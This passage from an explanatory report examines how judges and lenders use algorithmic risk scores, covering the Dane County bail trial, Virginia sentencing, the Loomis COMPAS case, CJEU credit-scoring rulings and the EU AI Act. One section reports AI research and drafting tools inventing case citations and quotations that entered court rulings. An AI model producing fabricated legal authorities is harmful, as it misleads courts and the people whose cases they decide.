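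The difference between the two groups is easier to find. Suppose that 700 people in each group would have no new arrest if released. With the score hidden, the judge released 550 of them and so set needless cash bail for the other 150. With the score shown, the judge released 560 and set needless cash bail for 140. If the true number is 750 instead of 700, the figures become 200 and 190, and the difference is still ten. Random assignment makes the unknown number about the same in both groups, so it cancels out:

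change in errors = (change in releases followed by a new arrest) − (change in releases with no new arrest)

In the example, this is −10 − 10 = −20, so showing the score prevented 20 errors per 1,000 hearings, although nobody knows how many errors the judge made in either group.

In the real data, showing the score made no significant difference to either kind of error or to the total. The same was true for white people, non-white people, men and women separately. Ben-Michael and colleagues call these estimates relatively precise, but they don't rule out effects large enough to matter to a county. Imai and colleagues used a slightly older version of the data. In that version, the commissioner released 211 people who had a new arrest and 494 who did not when the score was hidden, compared with 202 and 503 when he saw it. A simple calculation from these counts gives an error rate 1.7 percentage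 points lower with the score, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9 points lower to 5.5 points higher. Adjusting for differences between the groups, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did, may narrow that range somewhat.

They also looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended release. Seeing the score did not make the commissioner noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject. His correction rate is unknown because calculating it would require knowing how many of the 173 cash bail recommendations he followed were wrong.

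### If the score decided alone

The trial had no group in which the PSA made the decision, since the law leaves the decision to a person. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still compare the PSA with the commissioner, because the staff had calculated a recommendation for everyone. When the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison.

Suppose in the hypothetical group with the score hidden, the judge released 200 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and 60 of them had a new arrest. The judge made 60 errors on these cases, and the PSA would have made 140. The judge also set cash bail for 100 people whom the PSA would have released, so we don't know whether they would have had a new arrest if released. If none of them would have, the judge was wrong about all 100 and the PSA was right. If all of them would have, the judge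 was right about all 100 and the PSA was wrong. The PSA alone would therefore have made anywhere from 20 fewer errors than the judge to 180 more.

This is why researchers can give only bounds for the score alone. The randomised trial helps tighten these bounds because the commissioner sometimes releases people in one group who are similar to those for whom he sets cash bail in the other. But some people's outcomes remain unknown no matter how the researchers combine the groups.

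Bounds can still settle some questions. In the example, the PSA would have set needless cash bail for 140 of the 200 people the judge released, while the judge set it for at most 100 of the others. So the PSA would have set at least 40 more needless cash bails than the judge, whatever the missing outcomes were. In the Dane County data, the PSA alone would also have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the commissioner, while the number of releases followed by a new arrest generally did not differ significantly. Among non-white people, the PSA's total error rate was also significantly higher than the commissioner's.

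Which system is better therefore depends on how bad each error is. In the example, the best case for the PSA is that it avoids 60 releases followed by a new arrest and causes 40 extra needless cash bails. Even then, the judge is better if a needless cash bail is more than 1.5 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. In Dane County the corresponding threshold, which also allows for chance, was 1.78. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. Someone who thinks a new crime is much worse than a few days in jail for a person who would have stayed out of trouble therefore can't use this analysis to argue for either keeping the commissioner or replacing him.

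Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model that is now well out of date, and used it to choose between release and cash bail. Its choices would also have led to more needless cash bail than the commissioner's. A newer model might do better, but these inputs would still leave out what the police officer and the defender had said.

### The final results

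The PNAS paper was published in September 2025 but uses interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases, and it presents its results as an illustration of the method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a short summary by Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), had already given results for the whole trial. The summary doesn't include the comparison with the PSA alone, but it reports what happened to people after their hearings.

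Seeing the score again moved commissioners' decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when he didn't. But 28% of people whose commissioner saw the score were arrested again, compared with 27% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Showing the score also had no significant effect on missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail or the measures of racial fairness.

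Danser and colleagues suggest two likely reasons but stress that neither is certain. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County. Among those who spent at least a day out of jail, people with high scores for missing court were only modestly more likely to miss it than people with low scores. The other is that cash bail made little difference to how people behaved. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would do something such as miss court on a signature bond but not with cash bail, and that the other 95% would behave the same way under either.

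The second explanation also raises a problem for the count of errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat cash bail as the right decision for anyone who would be arrested again after release. If that person would have been arrested again with cash bail too, it is unclear what the bail achieved. In the first year's data, 22% of people given cash bail without the score were arrested again anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen under both options, which their method does not consider.

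Hanson had expected a different result. In December 2019 he told the researchers that the PSA was "the best tool I have" and that it improved his decisions. When they asked what he would say if it had no effect on missed court dates, new arrests or time in jail, he replied, "I'd be astonished." He knew which facts went into the score, could see what had produced each result, and had spotted what he considered flaws in its design. But he had no measurement of how well the scores predicted behaviour in his own county. He could hardly have worked that out from his hearings, just as the physicians treating the made-up Lyndsay syndrome could not work out from 60 patients that the AI's labels meant nothing.

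According to the Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019), the county planned to provide the score at every first hearing for people in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final results.

### How the design may have affected the result

The trial covered one county and mostly one commissioner, so it can't show how much judges differ in their use of a score. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that the design of such a trial also influences how the judge behaves. They propose three ways this could happen:

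- A judge who sees the score in only half of cases may ignore it in order to treat everyone consistently, but might rely on it if it were always there.
- A judge may stop responding to warnings of high risk if there are too many of them.
- A judge who learns that the score was wrong may trust it less in later cases.

If any of these is true, the 5.6-point rise in agreement partly reflects the researchers' choices, such as showing the score in half of cases, and is a poor guide to what happens when a court uses the score every day.

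Hanson described a different problem. As he got used to the PSA, he felt better able to guess what it would have shown in cases without a printout. If the score taught him to pay more attention to recent missed court dates in every case, both groups would get better decisions, and comparing them would show no benefit. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to limit such carry-over by using only each person's first case. This prevents the commissioner from remembering someone's earlier score, but not from learning the formula. In this respect, a simple score is harder to test than an opaque one, because a judge can't work out a neural network's output in his head.

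The calculation of errors also relies on the assumption that the score affects defendants' behaviour only through the bail decision, which was not quite true. The commissioner usually mentioned the PSA when announcing his decision, so defendants could tell whether he had it. More importantly, the staff who supervised released people generally used the level of supervision on the printout when there was one and their own judgement when there was not. If closer supervision prevented some missed court dates or new arrests, the comparison would wrongly attribute that effect to the commissioner's decisions.

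A trial could avoid some of these problems by assigning whole courts or judges to see the score in every case, in half of cases or in none. Raji and Liu point to similar designs in economics. Such a trial would need many more judges than Dane County has.

### Compared with other combinations of people and AI

Few studies compare a person, a machine and the two together on real decisions. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people and machines together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as setting bail does, while combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something.

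Dane County fits this pattern only partly. The commissioner seems to have done about as well with the score as without it, although the first year's data could not have detected a small loss. The score alone probably did worse. Since combinations in the meta-analysis did better where the person had outperformed the AI, one would have expected the score to help the commissioner somewhat.

Hanson may have gained little because the PSA mostly gave him information he already considered. He said its inputs included most of the factors he thought important. If he and the PSA therefore made many of the same mistakes, the result would fit Guo and colleagues' proof about overlapping errors. The staff searched more databases than Hanson had time for, so the printout sometimes contained an old conviction or a missed court date that he would not have found. But the trial tested these facts and the score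 together, and the combination did not measurably reduce errors.

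## Judges who depart from risk scores in Virginia and a large US city

One commissioner made most of the decisions in Dane County, so the trial there could not show whether some judges are better than others at rejecting a score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who saw a score in each of the 37,855 cases they decided between October 2016 and March 2020.

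The city had built its own algorithm. Like Dane County's PSA, it turns points into two six-point scores, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, but it also counts whether the defendant is on probation or parole. It recommends detention for people with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else. The judges were well placed to understand the reasons for a score, because they had training in the system and their report listed every factor. The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a description of the charges and the defendant's address.

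The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations for release and 54% of those for detention. They usually decided based on the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and which prosecutors almost never attended.

### How random assignment helps

A judge may override a recommendation just because she is stricter or more lenient than the people who designed it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The more accurate of the two was the one whose releases led to less misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests.

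The selective labels problem arises here too, because judges detained some of the people the algorithm would have released. But the judges worked in rotating shifts around the clock, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant got, and each judge saw a similar mix of people.

Suppose an algorithm would release the 80% of defendants with the lowest risk scores. Judges who release 80% of this group see misconduct in 12% of the people they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%. Extending the line gives an estimate of 14% if the whole group is released. A judge who releases 80% of all her defendants and sees misconduct in 17% of them therefore does three percentage points worse than the algorithm.

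Extending the line is the weak point of the method. Without it, and with no assumptions about the people who stayed in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. However, the line doesn't have to go far, because at the lower scores at least one judge generally released everybody. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for every possibility beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

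### How the judges did

The main estimate is that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by picking people at random, though this figure is much less certain (standard error 14 points).

The defendants the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants, including those in jail. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the rate but raised the number of incidents, because more people would have been free. The judges released 83% of defendants, which led to about 13 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants, compared with about 15 if they had released everyone.

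These results look much worse for judges than those from Dane County, where following the score alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the commissioner's decisions did. One reason is that the Dane County comparison counted the strictness of the recommendations against the score, while comparing judges and scores at the same release rate removes that effect. The commissioner also heard from lawyers before he decided.

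Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. They used these weights because the judges might have been more worried about violent crime than about missed court dates, even though the law in this city allows judges to consider only the total amount of misconduct.

### Facts that helped and facts that misled

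The estimates are too noisy to rank individual judges, so Angelova and colleagues split them into two groups. The weaker group contains the judges with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and the stronger group contains the rest. Misconduct was 3.5 points higher than under the algorithm in the weaker group and 1.5 points lower in the stronger one. Luck can't explain all of the difference between the groups, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

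Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts it had already counted in much the same way. Both also made the same mistake with people who were already on probation or parole. They were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release them than other people with the same score, even though the score already included that fact. The groups differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have.

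| Information outside the algorithm | Did it predict misconduct? | What the weaker judges did, compared with the stronger ones |
|---|---|---|
| No phone number, or an address in another state | Not much | Released fewer of these people |
| A charge of violence against an adult | Yes | Released more of these people |
| A warning from court staff, such as a threat to a victim | Yes | Released more of these people |
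| A recent case in which someone else, on release, was arrested for a serious violent crime | Probably not | Cut releases by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges barely changed |

The weaker judges also set cash bail 9.9 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score, and did particularly badly when they set it. The report contained nothing about a defendant's finances, so judges had to guess whether the person could pay. Stronger judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If those conditions kept some defendants out of trouble, part of the stronger judges' success came from the conditions rather than from better predictions.

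Judges' years of experience made no difference, unlike in the mammography experiment, where the very experienced radiologists corrected far more errors. This may be because radiologists can learn from biopsies, while judges get no feedback of that kind on the people they detain. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

Angelova and colleagues built a model that imitated the weaker judges' habits, using facts coded from the reports, but it explained only about 1 point of the 3.5-point gap between the groups. The rest seems to come from judges treating similar people differently for no visible reason. A model of the stronger judges did about as well as the algorithm, so the coded facts don't explain why those judges did better either.

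### Sentencing in Virginia

An override is harder to call a mistake in sentencing than in that city's bail decisions, because a bail judge there has one legal aim, while a sentence can also reflect how much someone is to blame. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a risk score that Virginia introduced statewide in 2002 to keep low-risk people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences out of jail and prison.

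The score adds up points for age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record. If the total is below a cutoff, the cover sheet of the sentencing forms has a tick beside a recommendation for "alternative punishment", such as probation. Judges can find the points on a later page, but the forms don't show how often people with that score reoffend. Judges can ignore the tick and impose the usual sentence without explaining why.

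Judges often departed from the risk scores. *Risk Assessment as Policy* cites Stevenson and Doleac's figures showing that they overrode 57% of the recommendations for an alternative and 27% of those against one.

The tick still had some influence. In a 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac compared people just below the cutoff with nearly identical people just above it. Those with the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

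Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high scores, and the two changes cancelled out. To measure the net effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for the score with others who were not, before and after 2002. They estimated increases of 1.0 percentage point in incarceration and 0.8 points in new felony convictions within three years, but both could be due to chance (Stevenson and Doleac 2023, online appendix). The 95% confidence interval for new convictions runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of 1.8, so any benefit to public safety was probably small.

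Judges departed from the scores partly because they were lenient with young people. Defendants under 23 tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Use of the score still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, that increase would have been 15 points, but incarceration would have fallen overall, so the judges gave up some of the score's benefit to protect the young. Counting errors only by reoffending would class many of these decisions as mistakes, though the judges would probably disagree.

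The score also predicted reoffending only slightly better than chance. In a pair of people where one reoffended and the other didn't, the one who reoffended had the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model that used many more facts about each defendant, and its figure was 59%. A judge who ignored the score therefore lost little useful information. In the 2019 version of their paper, they report that judges appeared to use the score less over time, and they suggest that judges did not find it useful.

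### A more favourable analysis of the same system

Yi-Jen Ho of Tulane University examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and theft convictions in Virginia and came to a more positive conclusion. Tulane's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that a recommendation for an alternative to incarceration made low-risk drug offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration, fraud offenders 11% and theft offenders 6%. This fits what Stevenson and Doleac found at the cutoff. However, the Tulane figures cover only people who got the favourable recommendation, and a net effect must also include the people with high scores whose sentences went up.

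The larger disagreement is about reoffending. When the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration, about 14% of people reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with 25.7% if the judge incarcerated them anyway. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces both reoffending and incarceration.

That doesn't follow, because judges chose whom to incarcerate. They may have picked people who worried them for reasons outside the score, and those people might have reoffended more whatever the sentence. If so, the overrides partly corrected the scores, and the same figures would support the judges' decisions. In the 2019 version, Stevenson and Doleac used the cutoff to test another possible explanation, that jail made people more likely to reoffend. They found that incarceration lowered reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, partly because people in prison have less opportunity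 to commit crimes.

Ho found that judges treated Black and white defendants about equally on the basis of the scores alone, but more often refused Black defendants the recommended alternative. As a result, Black defendants got jail terms a month longer on average than similar white defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found that Black defendants got sentences about 12% longer than white defendants with the same score, after accounting for the sentencing guidelines and the judge. They found no evidence that the score changed the racial gap across the state, although the gap grew in the courts that seemed to rely on the score most. Judges can apply a tool unequally without changing the overall gap if they were already sentencing unequally before they had it.

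### Why some judges ignore the score

Some judges depart from the scores for practical reasons. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, mentions Virginia judges who had no training in the tool, and others who had no treatment or diversion programme to send people to. San Quentin News' *Risk Assessment Tools Designed Against Youth Offenders* cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with the tool.

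For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new sentencing tool. After years of public criticism, the state had removed the risk scores from what judges see. The tool now only advises them to order more information, usually a background report, about people with a low or high risk. Judges called it "useless" and "a waste of time", and some didn't know they were supposed to be using it.

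The judges' objections were mostly reasonable. In many counties, a judge could learn everything in the background report by talking to the defendant, and ordering the report could keep the defendant in jail for another 60 days. Pruss doesn't think distrust of technology explains much, since most of the judges wanted more data. More than half wanted more useful information, such as which programmes work best for people with drug problems.

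For *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three places that used the Public Safety Assessment, the same score as in Dane County. Judges liked the score most when it used the facts they already considered important, and they tended to treat it as confirmation of their own decision. They were ready to override it when a victim was afraid of the defendant, or when the defendant had a mental illness or a weapons charge. Several wanted evidence that it worked in their own area.

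One judge guessed that judges alone are right 50% of the time, the tool alone 60%, and the two together 80%. The city's bail data contains no evidence of such a gain for the typical judge.

### What happens when judges follow the advice more often

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined how bail judges responded to recommendations to release people. Fifteen percent of the judges followed these recommendations less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The judges who often followed them released more than three times as many defendants as those who rarely did, but the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller among the judges who followed the recommendations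 more.

This suggests that many of the overrides kept people in jail without making anyone safer. It is consistent with the results from the city, where most judges would have done better by accepting the algorithm's ranking. But it covers only advice to release, so it provides little evidence about whether judges should accept advice to detain. When the judges in the RAND study departed from the advice, it was often because they gave more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge than the tool did.

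### Which kind of understanding would help

Knowing the reasons for a score does not seem to separate good judges from bad ones. Every judge in the city could see the factors behind the score, and the two groups used those factors almost identically. Seeing the factors also didn't stop judges from counting probation and parole twice. A report could address this double counting by noting beside each fact whether the score already includes it.

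Knowing what the score leaves out is more promising, because the stronger judges gained their advantage by using that information. But the weaker judges also used facts that the score left out, and often chose the wrong ones. A judge who is told only that the algorithm leaves out addresses may conclude that she should consider them. She also needs to know that an address in another state does little to predict whether someone will come back to court.

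Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which of the facts the algorithm omits are relevant, and giving them regular feedback on the people they release. They also suggest adding the useful facts to the algorithm, which would help even judges who never learn. None of these proposals has been tested yet. Since the coded facts explain so little of the stronger judges' success, a list of good and bad facts might not help much.

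The reasons behind a score may matter more in sentencing, where the judge's aims can differ from the score's purpose. San Quentin News reports an analysis of COMPAS which found that about 60% of its score for violent reoffending came from age. A judge who sees only "high risk" may take it as a sign of bad character. If she knows that the defendant's score is high mostly because he is 19, she can decide whether his age should count against him.

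### Over-reliance in court

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on risk assessment in criminal courts. They concluded that it has so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override it. If so, most judges probably don't defer to risk scores without thinking.

Recommendations can have a large effect on close cases even when their average effect is modest. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may get less of the blame if someone released on the algorithm's advice commits a crime.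 This would be true even if the judge thought the algorithm was useless, so understanding the score better would do little to change that kind of reliance.

People with less independence than judges may defer much more to a tool's advice. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool that advised US immigration officers on whether to detain people. The officers almost never overrode its advice to detain.

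The review also leaves out AI that does legal research or drafts documents, and courts have made some mistakes with these tools. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. An opinion by Julien Neals in New Jersey, in a securities case, contained invented quotations. An order by Henry Wingate in Mississippi named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted state law. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with a draft. Both said that the rulings had gone out without their chambers' usual review.

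The same summer, an appeals court in Georgia threw out a divorce order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The trial judge had signed the order, which one side's lawyer had apparently drafted, and the appeals court suspected that AI had invented the cases.

These incidents don't contradict Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, and they can't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted drafts courts have checked properly or how many errors have gone unnoticed. But they show that judges' resistance to risk scores doesn't protect them from other kinds of AI. A risk score is one more opinion on a question the judge still has to answer, while a finished draft can become the ruling if nobody reads it closely. Someone could have caught these errors by looking up the cases and quotations before the judge signed, without any explanation of how the software worked.

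## Court rulings on scores that could not be inspected

The judges in Dane County and in the mid-Atlantic city could see every fact behind a risk score. Other courts and many lenders use scores whose makers keep the calculation secret, and some people disadvantaged by those scores have sued. In these cases, judges have had to decide what the user of a score must know about it, and whether a decision still counts as human when the person making it nearly always follows the score.

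### Loomis and the COMPAS score

The best-known American case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the trial judge ordered a background report, which came with an assessment by COMPAS, software that the company Northpointe had designed to help corrections departments place, manage and treat offenders.

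COMPAS takes facts from a person's criminal file and an interview and compares them with data on other offenders. It produces a bar chart that rates, from one to ten, the person's risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

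Northpointe treated the calculation as a trade secret and did not disclose how COMPAS weighted its factors. Loomis argued that using the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He said that he could not check whether the score was accurate, and that it described a group of people instead of him. He also objected that it took his gender into account.

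The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all of these arguments. It pointed out that the report listed 21 questions and answers about Loomis's history, including his 12 earlier arrests, so he could check those facts and argue that the score was wrong. The judge had seen only the same report as Loomis. This is a fair answer to the worry about false inputs, but it doesn't address mistakes in the weights. If COMPAS counted arrests far too heavily, Loomis could confirm the 12 arrests but would have no way to show the error.

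The court agreed that COMPAS, which relies on group data, can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person. It expected judges to use their discretion, just as Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a score in about 10% of cases. The court also held that including gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender. Loomis thought that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought that it compared men with other men, but neither side could prove it because the scoring method was secret.

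### "Considering" a score without relying on it

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS within limits. They may not use the scores to decide whether to lock someone up or how severe the sentence should be, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

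The sentence Horne gave Loomis was upheld because Horne later said it "would have been exactly the same" without the score. He may well have been right, given Loomis's record, but people are not very good at knowing how much a score has influenced them. The Dane County commissioner thought he paid little attention to the violence flag, and he could hardly have noticed that seeing the printout made him harsher on people who were flagged. A judge who sees a high score and then lists other reasons for a long sentence has the same difficulty knowing how much the score mattered, and an appeals court can read only the listed reasons.

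Freeman argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016) that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. A defender of the ruling could reply that the secret score probably made no difference in his case, but then it is harder to see why the judge needed it.

### What the required warnings tell a judge

The court also required every background report with a COMPAS score to include written warnings.

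| Warning | What a judge can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weights factors and calculates scores | Nobody in court can give the full reasons for this score |
| The scores use group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk person | What a high score means |
| Some studies question whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk | The errors may fall unevenly, by an unknown amount |
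| COMPAS uses a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant updating | The accuracy in Wisconsin is unknown |
| Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing | The score answers a different question from the judge's |

The warnings are most useful for understanding what COMPAS predicts. A judge who reads them should no longer think that a score of nine describes Loomis in particular, or that it measures how much punishment he deserves. The warnings are less useful for understanding what COMPAS leaves out, because they don't list any missing facts.

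The bar charts do not show the reasons for an individual score. According to the state's own guidance, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even without ever having committed a violent offence. A judge who sees only the bar chart may assume that the person has been violent before.

The warnings contain no figures on how often or where COMPAS is wrong, partly because the evidence conflicted. A New York study found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, but a 2010 study for the same system concluded that it was reliable, though its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. ProPublica, a news organisation, examined about 10,000 defendants in Florida and found that Black defendants were far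 more likely than white ones to get a wrongly high score. Northpointe disputed this finding. The court said it was in no position to judge the science.

A judge who reads that "some studies" raise questions therefore doesn't know how much to discount a score, or for whom. The warning is also the same in every case, so it can't help the judge identify which scores are wrong. General suspicion did little to protect Skitka's students from wrong instructions, and general warnings could have just as little effect on judges or make them reject good and bad scores alike. A table showing how often Wisconsin defendants with each score reoffended, by race and age, would be more useful, but the state had not done the study needed to make one.

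Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the ruling but complained that the court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She wanted trial judges to explain on the record the strengths and weaknesses of any risk tool they considered. That would at least show whether a judge had understood the warnings and give an appeals court more to review than a statement that the score had made no difference.

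She also cited a study in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. If that holds generally, courts could use a score that is just as accurate and that anyone can check.

### SCHUFA and the defence that a human decides

The Wisconsin court allowed the use of the score partly because the judge could disagree with it. In a case about credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) looked more closely at whether anyone actually disagreed with them. SCHUFA, a German company, supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely a consumer is to repay. A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method,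 but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The defence was meant to keep SCHUFA outside this rule, because if only the lender decided, neither Article 22 nor the extra duty to explain the logic of an automated decision applied to SCHUFA.

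CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, took the article's three conditions in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the CJEU found it broad enough to include a calculated score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, so this was easy to establish.
3. The decision must have a serious effect. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

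So when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that calculates it is already making an automated decision, even if a bank employee later signs the refusal.

The CJEU also argued that if the score were only a preparatory step, OQ could be left with no one to explain the refusal. SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation of the score's logic, because it would not be the one deciding. The lender might owe her one, but it generally doesn't have the information. Treating the score as a decision makes SCHUFA responsible for explaining it. This treatment also makes such scoring unlawful unless an exception applies, for example because the person has explicitly consented or because a national law authorises it with suitable safeguards.

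The result depends heavily on the factual finding about what banks do. The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that this finding makes the score a decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment as covering banks whose staff take part in the process but follow the score nearly every time. The judgment would probably not cover a bank whose staff approved a third of low-scoring applicants after looking at their payslips.

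This is a more realistic test than asking whether a human had the power to disagree. But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that people are deferring to a score. The Dane County commissioner usually agreed with the recommendation even when he could not see it. Careful loan officers might also refuse most low-scoring applicants without seeing their scores. To find out whether its officers were deferring, a bank would have to hide the score in some cases, as Dane County did.

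The test also counts overrides whether or not they were right. A bank could weaken the claim that it draws strongly on the score by approving more low-scoring applicants at random. This would raise both the correction rate and the wrong-override rate without helping anyone make better decisions.

### What explanation a person can demand

The next question was what an explanation has to contain. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it disclosed a score that contradicted the refusal by suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

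An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not given her meaningful information. She then had to fight to get the ruling enforced. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she needed the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor and the ranges it had used. The expert also wanted her to have a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the agency's account was true.

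In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse withholding the explanation. If the agency's actual calculation differed from the one it had described to CK, it also had to explain the difference.

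The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. An agency could say, for instance, that an applicant would have passed with three years at her address instead of one, and that a higher income would have made no difference. She could then check the date she moved in, or object that the time she has lived there is weak evidence of whether she can pay €10 a month. The agency would not have to publish its formula, but she would still have to trust that its statement was true.

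The CJEU treated trade secrets differently from the Wisconsin court in *Loomis*, where neither the defendant nor any of the judges could see the formula. Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. CK may never see the formula herself, but an independent body can. The CJEU also ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

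Both European rulings protect applicants with bad scores but do little to help the loan officer, who has to notice an error in a score before refusing someone. An applicant may even be entitled to learn more about a score than the employee who acted on it.

The right to an explanation in these cases is also limited to automated decisions, so a person whose lender gives a score only moderate weight can't use it, even if the score changed the outcome.

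### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly fills both gaps. Its Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include most AI for assessing creditworthiness, some AI for courts and the police, and much medical AI. Makers must design these systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, especially when the system makes recommendations to a person who decides. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

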